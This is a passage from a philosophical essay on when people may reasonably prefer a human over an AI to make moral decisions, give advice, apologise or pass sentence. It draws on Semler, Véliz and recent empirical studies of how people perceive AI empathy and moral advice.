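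Semler traces the difference to two things the machine lacks. It has no welfare or rights, assuming these depend on consciousness, so nobody can wrong it. It also feels nothing, so it can't return anyone's affection. She asks us to imagine that Ernie loves Bert, who only pretends to love him. However well Bert pretends, Ernie would think differently of the relationship if he found out. She accepts that many people feel real love for chatbots and may benefit from them, but she compares this to loving a celebrity who doesn't know you exist.

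She concludes that we may prefer a person to make a decision when it depends on a relationship of mutual feeling, or when we would want whoever decided wrongly to feel bad about it.

By these tests, a machine could help Ana by estimating how long her savings would last or explaining what her father's illness will probably involve, because neither task depends on shared feeling. But she may want to talk to her brother about whether to go, because he loves their father too and will also have to live with the result. A machine might predict her regrets more accurately than he can, but it couldn't give her advice from someone who shares those feelings and consequences.

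Semler thinks it is generally wrong to go further and let existing AI systems make serious moral decisions, even if they are accurate, because what should be a person's action becomes merely a system's behaviour. If a program chose and Ana simply complied, her father would have her company without her having decided to give it. Semler allows an exception when the person affected waives the objection. Another may arise in a few tragic choices, where every option leaves some wrong behind and it might be better to spare the person who would otherwise have to decide. Ana might welcome being spared the decision, though her father might not welcome it.

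Triage is a harder case. Suppose a hospital program ranks forty patients by urgency. The patients are strangers to the staff and mainly need to be judged by the same standard, so the ranking resembles the mechanic's queue. But if two patients need the last ventilator, the family of the one who doesn't get it may want a person to have made that choice and to live with the memory of it.

Semler assumes that the person and the machine are equally competent, but hospitals can't. Suppose doctors overlook 12 urgent patients in every thousand and the program overlooks 8. Choosing the doctors so that someone will feel responsible would then mean overlooking four more patients in every thousand. Few families would agree to that in advance. It might be better for the program to rank the patients and for a doctor to confirm the decisions most likely to lead to a death.

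That doctor would need enough time and authority to overrule the program. Sparrow et al. (2025) warn in *The Testimony Gap* that using AI can lead to people being unfairly blamed for things they couldn't control. A doctor who approves forty rankings in a minute would be in that position.

In sentencing, the case for a human is stronger. Semler argues that jurors must be able to have a real relationship with the defendant as equal members of a moral community. This sounds odd at first, because courts keep a defendant's friends off the jury. Her better argument, which she takes from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, is that a juror could one day be the defendant. So could a judge, but a machine will never stand trial under the law it applies. Véliz points out that locking up a robot wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value freedom. A machine that sent people to prison would therefore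 take away something that could never matter to it.

This argument is about who may condemn a person, so a machine could still help with the calculation. A program could show a judge the sentences similar offenders had received, which might reveal that the judge had been harsher on some groups than others.

### Whether correction and compensation can replace guilt

Suppose a hospital program tells Ana that her father has at least a year to live, so she goes abroad for a month. He dies in the second week. The hospital finds and corrects the error in the program, pays for her flights, and compensates her for her distress.

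Correcting the program serves some of the purposes of guilt better than guilt does. A doctor who felt terrible might be more careful next time, but her remorse wouldn't improve other doctors' estimates, whereas one repair to the program could improve its estimates in every hospital that uses it. Compensation can't give Ana the two weeks, though it can cover the exact cost of the flights.

A machine might go further and imitate the structure of guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, whom Semler discusses, argue that a company can do everything guilt does in a person. It can accept fault, keep its attention on the failure, make amends, and change whatever led to the failure. Semler agrees that a machine could do this too, and thinks it would sometimes be enough. But she imagines an oil spill for which a company, and no particular employee, is responsible. The company pays for the damage and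 reviews its safety procedures, but people still want someone to feel bad about the spill.

Because Ana can't see what the doctor feels, a well-acted apology would comfort her as much as a sincere one until she found out it was acted. She would then feel cheated, which suggests that she had wanted the doctor to be sorry and not only to look it. A machine that said it felt terrible would be giving her an acted apology. It could truthfully say that the estimate was wrong and that she had lost something irreplaceable because of the error, and it could tell her what the hospital had changed.

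People may want someone to feel sorry even when no one ought to. When a healthy tree falls on a car, the driver's family may want a culprit although there isn't one. The hospital's case is different, because people chose the program, decided how much to test it, and let it speak to families. Véliz worries that these people will escape responsibility if we blame algorithms. She calls punishing a robot mere staging. On Semler's account, punishing a machine couldn't wrong it, even if it had done nothing wrong, so such punishment has little in common with punishing a person.

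Compensation also has to come from people, because a machine with no interests loses nothing by paying and the money has to belong to someone. A hospital can use correction to do much of what guilt does for future patients, and money to do some of what guilt does for Ana. For the apology, it should send a person who had the power to prevent the error. If everyone involved had been careful, that person could honestly express sorrow but not guilt, and Ana might have to accept that nobody owed her more.

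### What people say they want from a machine

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of how much the supposed source of sympathy matters. The 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies that a language model had written. The researchers told some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated a reply lower if they suspected that a person had used AI to help write it.

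The label mattered most when a reply expressed shared feeling or care, and less when it mainly showed understanding. This fits Semler's distinction, since a machine without feelings could still understand why Ana was upset but couldn't share the feeling. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they also tended to choose a person over an AI.

Onlookers can react differently. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human responders*, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) asked 556 people to compare replies to other people's experiences. Participants preferred the AI's replies to those of trained crisis responders, and labeling them as AI-written didn't reverse this preference. The participants were judging sympathy offered to somebody else, so they had less reason to care whether anyone really felt it.

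People's judgments of moral advice similarly depend on both what it says and who gives it. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. But people tend to trust an adviser less when they know it is a machine, as Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Even participants who agreed with a machine's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

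None of these results shows whether people or machines judge better. In Rubin's studies, a language model wrote the replies under both labels, so the difference in ratings can't reflect a difference in how well people and machines think. Suppose readers would rate a machine's advice 7 out of 10 and a person's advice 6.5 without labels, and that a human label adds 1 point. With labels, the person's advice would score 7.5 and the machine's 7, even though readers would prefer the machine's advice if it were unlabeled.

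The ratings without labels don't show which source judges better either, because Dillion's participants rated how good the advice seemed, and flattering advice can seem good too. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who acted on each kind of advice without knowing its source, and ask them years later whether it was right.

Ana's preference for a person still counts when she wants comfort. If a message comforts her less once she learns that a machine wrote it, the loss of comfort is real and she hasn't made a mistake. But when she wants to know whether morphine will shorten her father's life, her preference isn't evidence of whose answer is correct.
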